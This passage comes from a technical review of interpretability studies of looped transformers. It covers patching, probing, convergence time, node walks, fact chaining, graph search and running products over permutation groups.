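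Repeating the test after each iteration helps. A model that doubles its jumps would already hold the donor's answer after iteration 2, so patching it then would make it output 8. Patching it after iteration 1, when it holds node 11, would make it output 2.

Sesodia and colleagues ran both versions. With a shared cycle, the donor's answer took over in nearly every case once the patch came late enough, which is strong evidence that the model uses the patched state. With different cycles, the combined answer rose above chance in only one of five seeds of their main model, which is a reason not to assume that the state is simply a current node that can be moved along any set of arrows. However, Liang and colleagues reliably got the combined answer in the model that keeps its entity at the answer position.

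Several details can change the result:

- **Coincidences.** The predicted answers have to differ. If the combined walk happens to end at the donor's answer, that pair of prompts says nothing and the tester should drop it.
- **Positions.** Sesodia and colleagues found that patching only the position before the answer changed the first digit but rarely the second, so they also patched the position of the first digit.
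- **Repair.** Later iterations can undo a patch. Ouro tends to rebuild its original content in each iteration, so Wang and Reid had to repeat their changes in every remaining one. An answer of 9 after a single patch is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the state.

Replacing a whole vector also moves everything else in it, such as a record of how far the walk has got. A narrower test changes only the directions that a probe found. If w is one such direction, the tester can remove it:

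h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w))·w.

For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). Barez and colleagues call the method amnesic probing and note that it can fail in two ways, since performance might survive because the model has a second copy of the removed information, or drop because the removal damaged something else. The choice of probe matters too. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that linear probes fitted without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, favour directions that don't hold up under intervention.

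Patching can also separate which positions attention selects from what it retrieves there. In a test from *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, the donor's attention selects an entry that leads from node C to node D. In the receiver, the matching entry leads from C to a third node, E, and without a patch the receiver would answer B. Copying only the donor's attention weights should make the receiver answer E, because it retrieves its own entry from the newly selected position. Copying the retrieved content should make it answer D. The graph models gave the expected answer in 78% of cases with the first patch and 81% with the second, which is good evidence that the choice of position alone can redirect a step.

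### Convergence time

Probes and patches give detailed evidence about one iteration at a time. Convergence time gives a coarser measure that is easy to compare across many models. Let y(t, i) be the output decoded at position i after iteration t, and let T be the last iteration. For an input of length n, Zhang and colleagues define

τ(n, i) = the smallest k such that y(t, i) = y(T, i) for every t from k to T.

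τ is the iteration at which the output at position i reaches its final value and stops changing. The convergence time of the whole input, τ_max(n), is the largest τ over all positions. It is calculated only for inputs that the model solves, so it measures when the model finishes rather than how often it succeeds.

For the parity string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, the algorithms described earlier give these values:

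| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel scan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Constant-depth shortcut | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scan's output at position 5 is right after the first iteration, wrong after the second and right again after the third, so its convergence time is 3. The serial algorithm needs eight iterations, but on this string τ_max is only 6, because positions 7 and 8 were correct before the algorithm reached them. Zhang and colleagues treat convergence time as an upper limit on when the computation finished, but for parity it can also be earlier than that. Averaged over many strings, the serial algorithm's τ_max is about one less than the string's length.

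A single length therefore says little, and the useful quantity is how τ_max grows with the length.

| Length | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-depth shortcut | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flat |
| Parallel scan | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Logarithmic |
| Serial, two positions per iteration | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Linear |
| Serial, one position per iteration | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Linear |

If growth is linear, the slope also gives the frontier speed. A slope of one half means the frontier moves two positions per iteration.

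To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues trained parity models that received bit i only at iteration i, which forced them to work serially. The slope was 1.00, as expected. The evidence is weaker at the low end of the scale. Parity models with a fixed budget of 12 iterations, which served as the bounded case, gave slopes of about 0.4 over the short range of lengths they solved, while an ideal shortcut would give zero. A tester needs a wide range of solved lengths and enough iterations at each, since τ cannot exceed the number of iterations, T.

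Convergence time also shares the weakness of the logit lens, because it depends on the decoded output. A model could finish the computation early in some internal format and convert the result to an output only in its last iterations. Zhang and colleagues therefore make claims about mechanism only where patching supports them. They change the state at one position after one iteration, record which outputs change, and check that the boundary between changed and unchanged outputs moves at the speed they had measured from the outputs.

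### Why late iterations reveal so little

Two other tests need no reference algorithm. One skips an iteration and checks whether the answer changes, assuming that skipping a real step should make the answer worse. The other compares successive iterations, assuming that a repeated algorithm should do similar things each time. Zhang and colleagues argue that neither test provides evidence about the algorithm once the state has reached a fixed point.

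In their proof, G(h) = F(h, e) is one iteration with the input e held fixed. If the state reaches a point h\* where G(h\*) = h\*, every further application of G returns h\* again. A model that reaches h\* with ten iterations left therefore ends at h\* whether it runs all ten, seven or none, so skipping iterations can't change the answer.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between iterations. The attention pattern, the features that a tester extracts and the Jacobian of G (the matrix showing how each number in the new state changes with each number in the old one) all depend only on the current state. If the state is h\* at iterations 15 and 16, all three are the same at both iterations. The proof does not restrict what happened before the model reached h\*.

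Suppose two parity models each run for 20 iterations on eight bits. One works serially and finishes at iteration 8, and the other uses the shortcut and finishes at iteration 1. If both then keep their state unchanged, skipping iteration 15 harms neither model, and each model's state is the same after iterations 15 and 16. These two tests therefore can't distinguish the eight-step algorithm from the one-step one.

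Moving the skip to an earlier iteration doesn't help either, at least in a plain looped model. Since every iteration applies the same G, leaving out any k of them produces h(T − k), the state k iterations before the end. The test therefore shows only whether the answer had settled by then, which convergence time already measures. Zhang and colleagues propose skipping iterations from different starting points and report that the effect depends on the starting point. Under their definition of a skip, it can depend on the starting point only if the block or its input changes from one iteration to the next.

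Real models approach a fixed point but don't reach it exactly, so the argument holds only approximately. If each late iteration moves the state by at most ε, then h(T) and h(T − k) are at most k·ε apart. With ε = 0.01, skipping four iterations moves the final state by at most 0.04, which rarely changes an answer unless two outputs were nearly tied.

Zhang and colleagues tested 64 small models that all solved inputs of their training lengths but ranged from complete failure to complete success on longer ones. Fifty solved enough examples for the skip test, and in all fifty, skipping one iteration preserved every correct answer. Measures of similarity between iterations were at most weakly related to success on longer inputs. Such similarity may also be weak evidence of a repeated step in looped language models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and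 colleagues, 2026) found that in many of these models, each layer of the block settles to its own fixed point and attention stops changing. Similar attention patterns in successive iterations could then come from a state that has stopped changing rather than from a repeated step.

The argument requires the whole hidden state to stop changing, but τ only shows that the decoded output has stopped. A model could hold its answer at node 9 while a counter elsewhere in its state keeps running, and comparing iterations might then reveal the counter. Small movements don't prove convergence either, since a hundred movements of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 1. To rule out such drift, G has to pull nearby states together. If each iteration shrinks the distance between any two nearby states to a fraction L of what it was, the state is within ε/(1 − L) of the fixed point. For ε = 0.01, this bound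 is 0.02 when L is 0.5, but 1 when L is 0.99. Zhang and colleagues measured small movements but did not establish that their models contract in this way.

Models that mark each iteration, like those of Sesodia and colleagues, require the stronger assumption that the state is a fixed point of every remaining iteration. Even then, the Jacobians can differ because the block receives a different marker each time.

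The argument also doesn't apply to models that are still computing when the loop ends. In one group of 16 models trained on running products, the similarity of successive states did predict which models would handle longer inputs, because it separated those still computing from those whose computation had collapsed.

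## Walks and searches on graphs

The node walk used as an example so far comes from Sesodia and colleagues, who ran the most detailed test yet of whether a looped model takes one step per iteration. They trained looped and untied models on the walk, decoded their hidden states, and then replaced parts of those states. Researchers have looked inside far fewer models that search a graph, which requires keeping track of many nodes at a time instead of one.

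### Learning the walk

The looped models in this study have a shared block and an output layer, with no opening or closing layers and no input injection. The team varied the size of the block and the number of iterations. A two-layer block with 16 iterations, a four-layer block with 8, and an eight-layer block with 4 all have an effective depth of 32.

Training used targets only for the answer, not for intermediate states, but a curriculum made the task easier to learn. For the first 7,000 of 100,000 training updates, every walk had one step. The maximum length then rose steadily to 15 steps by update 30,000, and after that all 15 lengths were equally common.

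Training on walks of every length gives the model some indirect supervision on the intermediate nodes. No training target requires a four-step walk from node 3 to pass through node 6, but node 6 is the correct answer when a question asks for two steps from node 3. Sesodia and colleagues don't claim that their results would hold without training on every length.

A run counts as solving the task if its accuracy reaches 80% at every length from 1 to 15. The table shows how many seeds did so. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights.

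| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 iterations | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At the highest learning rate, untied models of every depth from 2 to 32 layers failed, but lowering the rate to 0.0003 removed most of the gap between the untied and looped models. Even at the highest rate, the 32-layer untied model solved the task in two of five seeds once the team also scored predictions made from layers 8, 16 and 24. An untied stack can therefore represent a solution, but the looped model finds one over a wider range of learning rates and somewhat sooner (after about 45,000 updates on average at the middle rate, against 55,000).

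Effective depth also matters. At the highest rate, no model with an effective depth of 8 or less solved the task. At an effective depth of 32, blocks of two, four and eight layers succeeded in at least four out of five seeds, but a 16-layer block with two iterations failed in every seed.

Besides sharing weights, the looped models add a marker for each iteration and start training with the output weights of every attention and feed-forward part at zero, so that each layer initially passes its input through unchanged. Without the marker, three of four looped seeds still solved the task. The zero start may matter more, and could explain some of the looped models' tolerance of high learning rates. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, used the same start for a related task and found that looped models trained from ordinary random weights behaved very differently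 from seed to seed.

### When each node becomes readable

Once both kinds of model could solve the task, Sesodia and colleagues compared how the models did it. The next table shows the first layer at which a linear probe on the position before the answer reaches a selectivity of 0.5, for four-step walks at the middle learning rate.

| Model | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
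| Looped, first seed | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, second seed | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, third seed | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Untied, first seed | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, second seed | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, third seed | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

Each iteration has four layers, so in the first looped seed the nodes become readable during iterations 2, 3, 4 and 5. In the untied model, almost nothing is readable until layer 25, and then all the nodes become readable within a few layers. In the third untied seed, the answer becomes readable before the node that leads to it.

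The untied model's first 24 layers may still be doing something, since the probes read only one position and the early layers could be joining arrows into longer jumps at other positions. But information clearly reaches the answer position on different schedules in the two models. Scoring the untied model's intermediate layers during training made its schedule look more like the looped model's. In one seed trained this way, the four nodes became readable at layers 10, 17, 22 and 24.

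The team then used eight-step walks to compare iteration budgets, probing only seeds that answered at least 95% of these questions correctly.

With 16 iterations, two of three seeds took about one step per iteration and finished by iteration 12. No further node became readable in the remaining iterations, so these models had also learned where to stop. With eight iterations, all three seeds needed about two iterations for the first step and caught up later by taking two steps in one iteration. With four iterations, both seeds took several steps per iteration.

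Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the model adapts its speed to its iteration budget, but a simpler explanation may be that each step takes a fixed number of layers. All three models have an effective depth of 32, so those with fewer iterations have larger blocks. The model with a two-layer block finishes in twelve iterations, or 24 layers, and the other two finish within 32, so all three take roughly three or four layers per step. If a step always takes that many layers, a larger block will fit more steps into an iteration whatever the budget. Separating the two explanations would require comparing blocks of the same size with different budgets. The team trained a four-layer block with four iterations, which solved the task in two of five seeds, but didn't probe it.

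The training budget doesn't fully determine the speed. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, a model with eight iterations for eight steps produced walks that advanced mainly two nodes per iteration. For running products, however, Zhang and colleagues also report a speed that depends on the training budget.

Testing longer walks in a single model gives better evidence for a repeated step, because the block stays the same. In one seed of the 16-iteration model, the probe signal on a 12-step walk peaked at iteration 4 for the second node and at iteration 16 for the twelfth, or 1.2 iterations per step. The model finished later than it did on eight-step walks. Selectivity never rose above 0.29 for nodes on the shorter backward route, but it reached at least 0.92 for every forward node.

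The remaining seed with 16 iterations answered 99% of eight-step questions correctly, yet nodes 2 to 7 never became readable. On four-step walks, its two middle nodes peaked at selectivities of 0.33 and 0.30, compared with 0.96 in a seed that showed the walk clearly. It may store the nodes in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at a different position, or it may solve the task some other way. The same architecture and training data can therefore produce an accurate model without a readable walk.

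### Whether the answer depends on those nodes

The logit lens results are less consistent than the probe results. In one seed of the eight-iteration model, stopping the loop after iteration t on an eight-step walk made the model output node t of the walk, with probability rising from 0.53 for the fourth node to 1.00 for the seventh. One seed with 16 iterations and one with four also showed the walk, but less clearly. The four-iteration seed gave the fourth node a probability of 0.46 after its second iteration and the sixth node 0.41 after its third.

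In the other seeds, the lens showed only the answer, and with budgets of four and eight iterations it did so reliably only after the last iteration. A tester who used only the lens on a single seed could have concluded either that looped models walk step by step or that they don't, depending on the seed.

The team first patched between pairs of six-step questions about the same cycle with different start nodes. In two of the three plotted seeds, patching after iteration 2 or later changed every answer to the donor's. In the third, this took until iteration 6. An untrained model gave neither the donor's answer nor the receiver's. The final answer depends on what the patched positions contain early in the loop, before most of the walk has happened.

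With a donor from a different cycle, the combined answer (the donor's current node moved along the receiver's arrows) appeared in 19% of cases in one seed when the patch came after iteration 5. It appeared at about the chance rate (one in 16) in the other four seeds and in every seed with 16 iterations.

The test may be too strict. Its predicted answer is right only if the donor has taken exactly t steps after t iterations. According to the probes on four-step walks, most seeds run about one step behind, because the first step takes two iterations. A patch after iteration 3 might therefore carry the donor's second node rather than its third, and the combined walk would not end at the predicted node. The only seed that gave the predicted answer is also the one that had caught up by the end of the four-step walks. Scoring the output against every possible handover point would settle whether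 the test is too strict.

Another possible, deeper reason for the failure is that the model might store the place in the prompt where the next arrow is written, alongside the number of the current node. The same place holds a different arrow in a prompt with a different cycle, so such a model would fail the test even though it walks step by step.

### Recalling a chain of facts

In the node walk, the prompt contains every arrow. Kohli and colleagues instead studied walks in which the arrows are facts the model has memorised. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model must recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that he was married to Yoko Ono. The experiments replace real people and songs with artificial entities and relations, each with its own token. A question gives the first entity and a list of relations, and training scores only the final entity.

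Untied models have particular difficulty with this task because a fact stored in the early layers can no longer be retrieved for the second step. A looped model reuses the same layers, so every fact is available at every iteration.

To test this, Kohli and colleagues taught their models 40,000 single facts but left 5% of them out of all the two-step training questions. They then asked two-step questions that combined only the left-out facts. An untied model with eight layers never learned to answer them. A four-layer block with two iterations, which has the same effective depth, learned to after about 7,000 passes through the data. With four iterations, it needed about 2,000 passes.

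The team applied the logit lens after every layer, looking for the intermediate entity at the first relation's token and for the answer at the second's. The looped model went through three stages in training:

1. It answered the questions it had trained on, but the intermediate entity was not reliably readable. This is what memorising whole questions would look like.
2. The intermediate entity became readable, followed by the answer at a greater depth, for new questions about facts it had practised combining.
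3. The same sequence appeared for the facts it had never combined.

In the untied model, the intermediate entity also became readable for the uncombined facts, but only from layer 7 of 8, and the answer never became readable.

Patching supports this account. The researchers corrupted the first entity and relation, restored the original state of the first relation's token at one depth, and measured how much the right answer recovered. In the looped model, restoring any layer of the first iteration had an effect. So the first iteration retrieves an entity that the second one uses, which matches the claim of one step per iteration. But the experiment covered only two steps and two iterations, so it is weak evidence of how the model would divide up a longer walk.

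Steps and iterations no longer matched one to one on longer walks. Training on these walks used 200 entities and 10 relations, and added questions one step longer each time the model reached 95% accuracy on the current length. A four-layer block with eight iterations learned walks of up to 16 steps, or at least two steps per iteration on average for the longest walks.

Running the trained models for extra iterations then extended their range. The model trained with eight iterations reached 24 steps, and one trained with six went from 13 steps to 17. None of the models did well on longer walks without the extra iterations, and models trained with four or fewer iterations gained nothing from them. When every model trained on walks of up to 12 steps, the one with six iterations reached 14 steps and the one with eight reached 19, as did a model whose number of iterations varied between two and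 eight during training. Untied models with up to 24 layers never succeeded on walks longer than those they had trained on.

The order of learning also suggests that the model learned a reusable rule. The model with a varying number of iterations took more than 1.3 million updates to master four-step walks, but needed very few additional updates to learn all walks up to 19 steps. We would expect this if the hard part was learning to take one step and the rest was repeating it. This evidence is behavioural, however, because the team decoded intermediate entities only for two-step questions. Nobody has shown which entity these models hold after, for example, the twelfth of 20 iterations.

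Kohli and colleagues found that extra iterations eventually did harm. They tracked the margin between the right entity's score and its strongest competitor's. For every model and walk length, the margin rose to a peak and then fell with further iterations, and the peak was lower for longer walks. A 20-step answer therefore has less margin to lose before it becomes wrong. Training with a varying number of iterations slowed the decline. Input injection, which other researchers have used against overthinking, didn't solve the problem on this task.

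In the same models, a rule that stopped the loop when the output probabilities barely changed often stopped it too early, while the model was still spreading its probability over many entities. A rule that also required the probabilities to be concentrated on a few entities gave better accuracy and used more iterations on longer walks.

An earlier version of the experiment had a more impressive result, but the models had learned a shortcut. They were trained on walks of up to 40 steps and did well on walks of 80. When the researchers replaced the hidden states for a 60-step question one at a time with states from another question, only changes near the last few relations had much effect, so the model was ignoring most of the walk.

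This worked because a relation could send several entities to the same one. If every relation sent each entity to a randomly chosen one, 200 possible entities would shrink to about 126 after one relation and about 32 after ten. Knowing the last few relations would then narrow down the answer considerably, wherever the walk began. In the final version of the task, each relation is a permutation, so no two entities lead to the same one and all 200 remain possible. The results on 24-step walks come from this version.

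### Looking for a search frontier

No published study appears to have decoded breadth-first search's growing set of reached nodes from the successive iterations of a looped transformer that learned to search.

The closest evidence comes from models that reason in "continuous thoughts". Such a model runs all its layers once, takes the final vector at the last position and feeds it back in as the next input. Each round reuses the same weights, as in a looped model, but adds a new position instead of updating the existing ones.

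Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer model of this kind can run breadth-first search. Let V(c) be the set of nodes within c edges of the start, and give each node v a vector u(v) of length 1, at right angles to all the others. In their construction, the thought after c rounds is

z(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) · Σ u(v), summed over every v in V(c).

The dot product of a node's vector with z(c) shows whether the node is in the set. If the search has reached four nodes, the dot product is 0.5 for each of them and 0 for every other node. In the next round, attention selects the arrows that start at a reached node and adds the nodes they point to. The feed-forward network removes the small contributions from other arrows and makes the remaining ones equal.

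The team then trained a two-layer model on questions of three or four steps and measured these quantities. Thoughts did resemble reached nodes more than unreached ones. Attention was less even than in the construction:

| Attention to arrows that start at | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreached nodes | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Any reached node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
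| Nodes on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Frontier nodes, along the solution path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

By the fourth round, an arrow on the solution path received nearly eight times as much attention as the average arrow from a reached node. A model that mostly followed the right path would produce similar numbers. Training also favoured this pattern, because the model had to predict the i-th node of the solution after i thoughts. When the team replaced that target with a random frontier node, the thoughts changed little. But both versions rewarded the model for producing frontier nodes, which training on the answer alone does not do.

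Later studies questioned whether the pattern depends on feeding thoughts back. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared a continuous-thought model with a control that used learned filler tokens instead of thoughts and so had no recurrence. After training on the same curriculum, both models showed the apparent frontier. Removing the thoughts at test time lowered the continuous-thought model's accuracy on graph questions from 98.0% to 97.8%.

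*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found much the same in pretrained models fine-tuned to use continuous thoughts. The final answer was already the most likely entity before the first thought and stayed that way. Models trained from scratch behaved differently. A four-layer model fell from 96.2% to 16.0% without its thoughts, and those thoughts showed some uncertainty between the correct next node and its neighbours.

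These results are more compatible than they first appear. Aswal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, which has enough layers and prior training to answer short graph questions in one pass without using the thoughts. The two-layer model of Zhu, Hao and colleagues is much less able to do this. A frontier in the hidden state is weak evidence of how a model reaches its answer if the model can answer without that state.

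Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, avoided this problem by making the thoughts necessary. Their four-layer model reads the question, produces six thoughts, and must then answer from the thoughts alone. They supervised only its answers during training, on questions of 3 to 6 steps, and it remained accurate on questions of 7 to 12 steps.

They first checked whether pairs of questions with similar frontiers also had similar thoughts. As the frontier moved outwards, it matched later thoughts, but a backward search from the candidate answers showed no such pattern. This comparison doesn't decode the frontier, because it doesn't show which nodes a thought contains.

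Their intervention is more convincing. Each question offers two candidate answers, only one of which is reachable from the start node. Cheng and Zhang swapped the ends of two arrows at a chosen depth, which made the other candidate correct. They then copied a single thought from the altered question into the original run. If the model searches outwards, an early thought should carry the effect of a swap near the start, but only a later thought should carry the effect of a deeper swap. They found this pattern on eight-step questions, but not in a control with filler tokens.

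They also traced the lookup to one attention head, which attends to an arrow based on its start node and retrieves information from its end node. When they kept only eight of the model's 20 attention heads and feed-forward networks during the thoughts, the model made the same choice as before on 90.9% of the longer questions, compared with 52.7% when they removed those eight instead.

With six thoughts for 12 steps, a thought usually covers more than one step. Accuracy also hardly changed with five or seven thoughts. Cheng and Zhang call this a "soft" loop and leave open whether a looped transformer would learn the same search.

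### Connectivity without a frontier

The graph-connectivity study by Yang and colleagues derives the intermediate states of a looped model exactly, using algebra instead of decoding. The state holds a number for every pair of nodes. Information spreads from every node at once, and its reach triples at each iteration. A tester who looked for a frontier moving out one edge per iteration would not find one, and a tester who expected the reach to double would get the timing wrong.

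The algebra also shows how a correct state goes bad. The model reports nodes i and j as connected if

h(i, j) / √(h(i, i) · h(j, j)) > 1/2.

In the earlier example, a block trained for three iterations on four-node paths is tested on a graph of two separate 16-node paths. Let q be the share of the graph's contribution that remains after the shrinkage described earlier. Once information has spread along both paths, the state holds (1 + q)/32 for two nodes on the same path and (1 − q)/32 for two nodes on different paths. The score for a pair on different paths is therefore (1 − q)/(1 + q), which rises above 1/2 when q drops below 1/3.

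With the weights that training converges to, q is about 0.61 after ten iterations and 0.22 after eleven. Yang and colleagues' formulas guarantee a perfect result for six to ten iterations, but at the eleventh the model joins the two paths.

This analysis assumes that training finds the propagation rule, but whether it does depends on the training graphs. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a similar simplified transformer, which with L layers can handle graphs whose connected nodes are at most 3^L edges apart. They proved that graphs within this limit push training towards the propagation algorithm, while graphs beyond it push training towards a rule based on each node's number of edges. When trained only on graphs within the limit, both the simplified model and a standard transformer learned the exact algorithm.

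Cheng and Zhang found a similar shortcut in practice. Their models without continuous thoughts did well on the training lengths, but the accuracy of two of them changed sharply when the number of edges pointing at each candidate changed and the correct path stayed the same. The answer in such a model doesn't depend on which nodes have been reached, so it is worth testing whether accuracy depends on edge counts before probing for the reached nodes of a search.

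## Running products, parity and regression

In the node walk, a model outputs only the last node, so a tester has to decode the earlier ones. In a running product, the model must output the combined result so far at every position, so every intermediate value is part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained about 170 small models, mainly on such tasks, and varied how many iterations they could run without changing the size of the block.

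### Composing rearrangements

Suppose three objects stand in a row, A B C. Operation s swaps the first two objects, and operation r moves the first object to the end. For the input s, r, s, r, the running product is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | s | r | s | r |
| Order so far | B A C | A C B | C A B | A B C |

The order of the operations matters. Here s followed by r gives A C B, while r followed by s would give C B A.

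Three objects can be rearranged in six ways. Doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same six, and each can be undone by one of the six. A set of operations with these properties is a group, and the group's word problem is to compute the product of a sequence of its elements. Zhang and colleagues gave each element its own token, so composing two elements amounts to looking up their product in a table.

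| Group | Elements | Number of elements | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | All rearrangements of four objects | 24 | 576 |
| Z60 | Numbers from 0 to 59, added modulo 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| A5 | Rearrangements of five objects that amount to an even number of swaps | 60 | 3,600 |
| S5 | All rearrangements of five objects | 120 | 14,400 |

S4 and Z60 have constant-depth shortcuts, but A5 and S5 have none of reasonable size unless the complexity conjecture mentioned earlier is false. A parallel scan works for all four groups.

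Most of the models repeat a two-layer block and have about 1.6 million parameters. During training, the sequences grew from 4 to 32 elements. Depending on the model, the number of iterations for a sequence of length n was 2n, n, n/2, n/4 or ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3. The last of these is enough for a scan that completes one round per iteration. The demand is the length divided by the number of iterations, which is how many positions a model must solve per iteration to finish in time.

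### Speed follows the training budget

On S4 and A5, every model that learned the task solved the sequence from left to right. Each iteration extended the solved portion by a nearly constant number of positions, and this number was about the same for short and long sequences. Neither a shortcut nor a scan would produce this pattern.

The frontier speed matched the demand during training. These are the results for S4:

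| Iterations for length n | Demand | Models | Median speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.51–0.52 |
| n | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.93–2.13 |
| n/4 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 3.60–4.00 |

Across 23 models at eight levels of demand, speed scaled as demand to the power 0.98 ± 0.04, where an exponent of 1 would mean exact proportionality.

For these running products, the budget sets the speed. All the models in the table have the same two-layer block, but they use about four layers per position at the lowest demand and half a layer at the highest. The node walk left this question open because its speeds were also compatible with a fixed number of layers per step.

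The models with generous budgets are surprisingly slow. The same block can move the frontier four positions per iteration, which would finish well within a budget of n iterations. Zhang and colleagues present the match between speed and budget as an empirical regularity. To show that training favors the slowest adequate solution, they would need to find faster solutions that are equally easy to learn under the same budget.

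If the frontier moves at a constant speed v, a sequence of length n needs about n/v iterations. A model with speed 2 needs 24 iterations for length 48, but the logarithmic rule would give it only nine, and the frontier would reach only position 18. At length 48, Zhang and colleagues tested an S4 model that had been trained with the logarithmic rule. The model scored far lower with nine iterations than with n/v iterations, which came close to the best result for any number of iterations.

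Their S5 models, which have a speed of 1, allow a closer check. Suppose that after t iterations the model has solved t of 32 positions and guesses the rest from 120 elements. Its accuracy should then be

t/32 + (1 − t/32)/120.

| Iterations | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Measured accuracy | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

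The agreement is very close for a formula with no fitted parameters. It is weaker at length 64, twice the training length. There, the measured accuracy after 32 iterations is 0.51, as predicted, but after 48 it is 0.64, not the predicted 0.75.

Extra iterations can also correct positions that a model fails to reach within its training budget. S4 models trained with the logarithmic rule had eight iterations for length 32 and got 69% of positions right. The same models reached 97% with 16 iterations but fell to 78% by 48 iterations, a clear case of overthinking.

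### Exceptions to the match

Under the logarithmic rule, the required speed rises from 0.8 positions per iteration at length 4 to four at length 32. The 16 small S4 models trained this way had a median speed of 2.00, too slow for the longest training sequences. The same block reached a speed of 4 when every length required it, so the block wasn't too small. Larger blocks were only somewhat faster, with a median of 2.73 for the largest.

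A scan would have met these requirements, but the models didn't learn one. They still didn't after learned positional encodings were added, which indicate each token's position and would help the model look up the right partner in a scan.

On A5, speed matched demand at the lower levels (0.48, 1.00 and 1.90 for demands of 0.5, 1 and 2) but reached only about 2.5 when the demand was 4. Parity has a minimum speed instead. However many iterations the models had in training, their frontier moved at least 1 to 1.5 positions per iteration. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention can combine several bits as easily as one, so a slower procedure wouldn't be any simpler. They summarise these limits as

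v ≈ min(max(n/T, v_free), v_max),

where T is the number of training iterations, v_free is the speed a model reaches without pressure, and v_max is the fastest it can learn.

Z60 follows the rule when budgets are loose. When they are tight, its models have no frontier at all, rather than a faster one. They may be using a version of the counting shortcut for parity, since order doesn't matter here either, but the speed measurements can't confirm this. Whatever the models learned is fragile, since at length 32 their accuracy fell from about 75% after 8 to 16 iterations to 5% after 48.

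### Damage and repair

A moving frontier in the outputs could be a side effect of how the model displays its results. Zhang and colleagues tested this by patching one position at a time in two models. In both, a patch damaged only later positions that the frontier had not yet passed. The boundary between positions that were vulnerable to earlier changes and those that were not moved at the same speed as each model's frontier.

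The absence of damage to earlier positions is weak evidence about the algorithm. The main models have no positional encoding, so they couldn't tell the order of their inputs if every token could attend to every other. Their tokens must therefore attend only to earlier ones, which prevents damage to earlier positions whatever the model computes. The moving boundary is much better evidence because it shows that a position depends on the values to its left only until the frontier arrives.

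Zhang and colleagues also located the part of the block that moves the frontier. Patches to the first layer's attention caused about ten times as much damage at other positions as patches to the second layer's attention. The first layer's attention therefore seems to carry most of the information from one position to the next.

Models differed in the average damage at the changed position itself when the frontier had already passed. The next table shows this damage on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

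| Model | Damage at the changed position |
|---|---|
| A5, n iterations | 0.02 |
| S4, logarithmic budget | 0.95 |
| S4, n/2 iterations | 0.96 |
| S5, n iterations | 0.99 |

The A5 model repaired the value within one iteration, so it must have had another source for that value, such as a second copy, or the previous product together with the input at that position. The other models stored each value once and never corrected it.

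Copying all the solved positions from one input's run into another's showed the same difference between the models. The S4 model kept 97% to 100% of the copied values to the end, while the A5 model kept 2% and returned to the right answers for its own input at almost every position. Someone who tested only the A5 model might conclude that the stored products don't matter, although the model computes them one position at a time.

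Changing the weights instead of the state can't isolate an iteration, because every iteration uses the same weights. Zhang and colleagues altered feed-forward weights that seemed most important for a chosen range of iterations. The damage built up throughout the loop and was no greater inside that range than outside it.

### Which runs learn the algorithm

Trained from scratch with n iterations, only 8 of 22 seeds learned A5. The others never got past the second position. No seed learned S5 with the usual curriculum of gradually longer sequences.

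The size of the composition table explains the difference better than complexity theory does, since A5 and S5 belong to the same complexity class. On sequences of two elements, which need a single lookup, small models mastered S4 after about 500 training updates, Z60 after 2,500 and A5 after 4,000. They hadn't mastered S5 after 40,000, although a wider model did after 6,500.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the wider model on pairs for a long first stage before introducing longer sequences. All ten seeds learned S5, and each got at least 92% of sequences completely right at twice the training length. The obstacle had been learning the table and the chaining at the same time. An attempt to force serial order by revealing one input per iteration failed for both A5 and S5.

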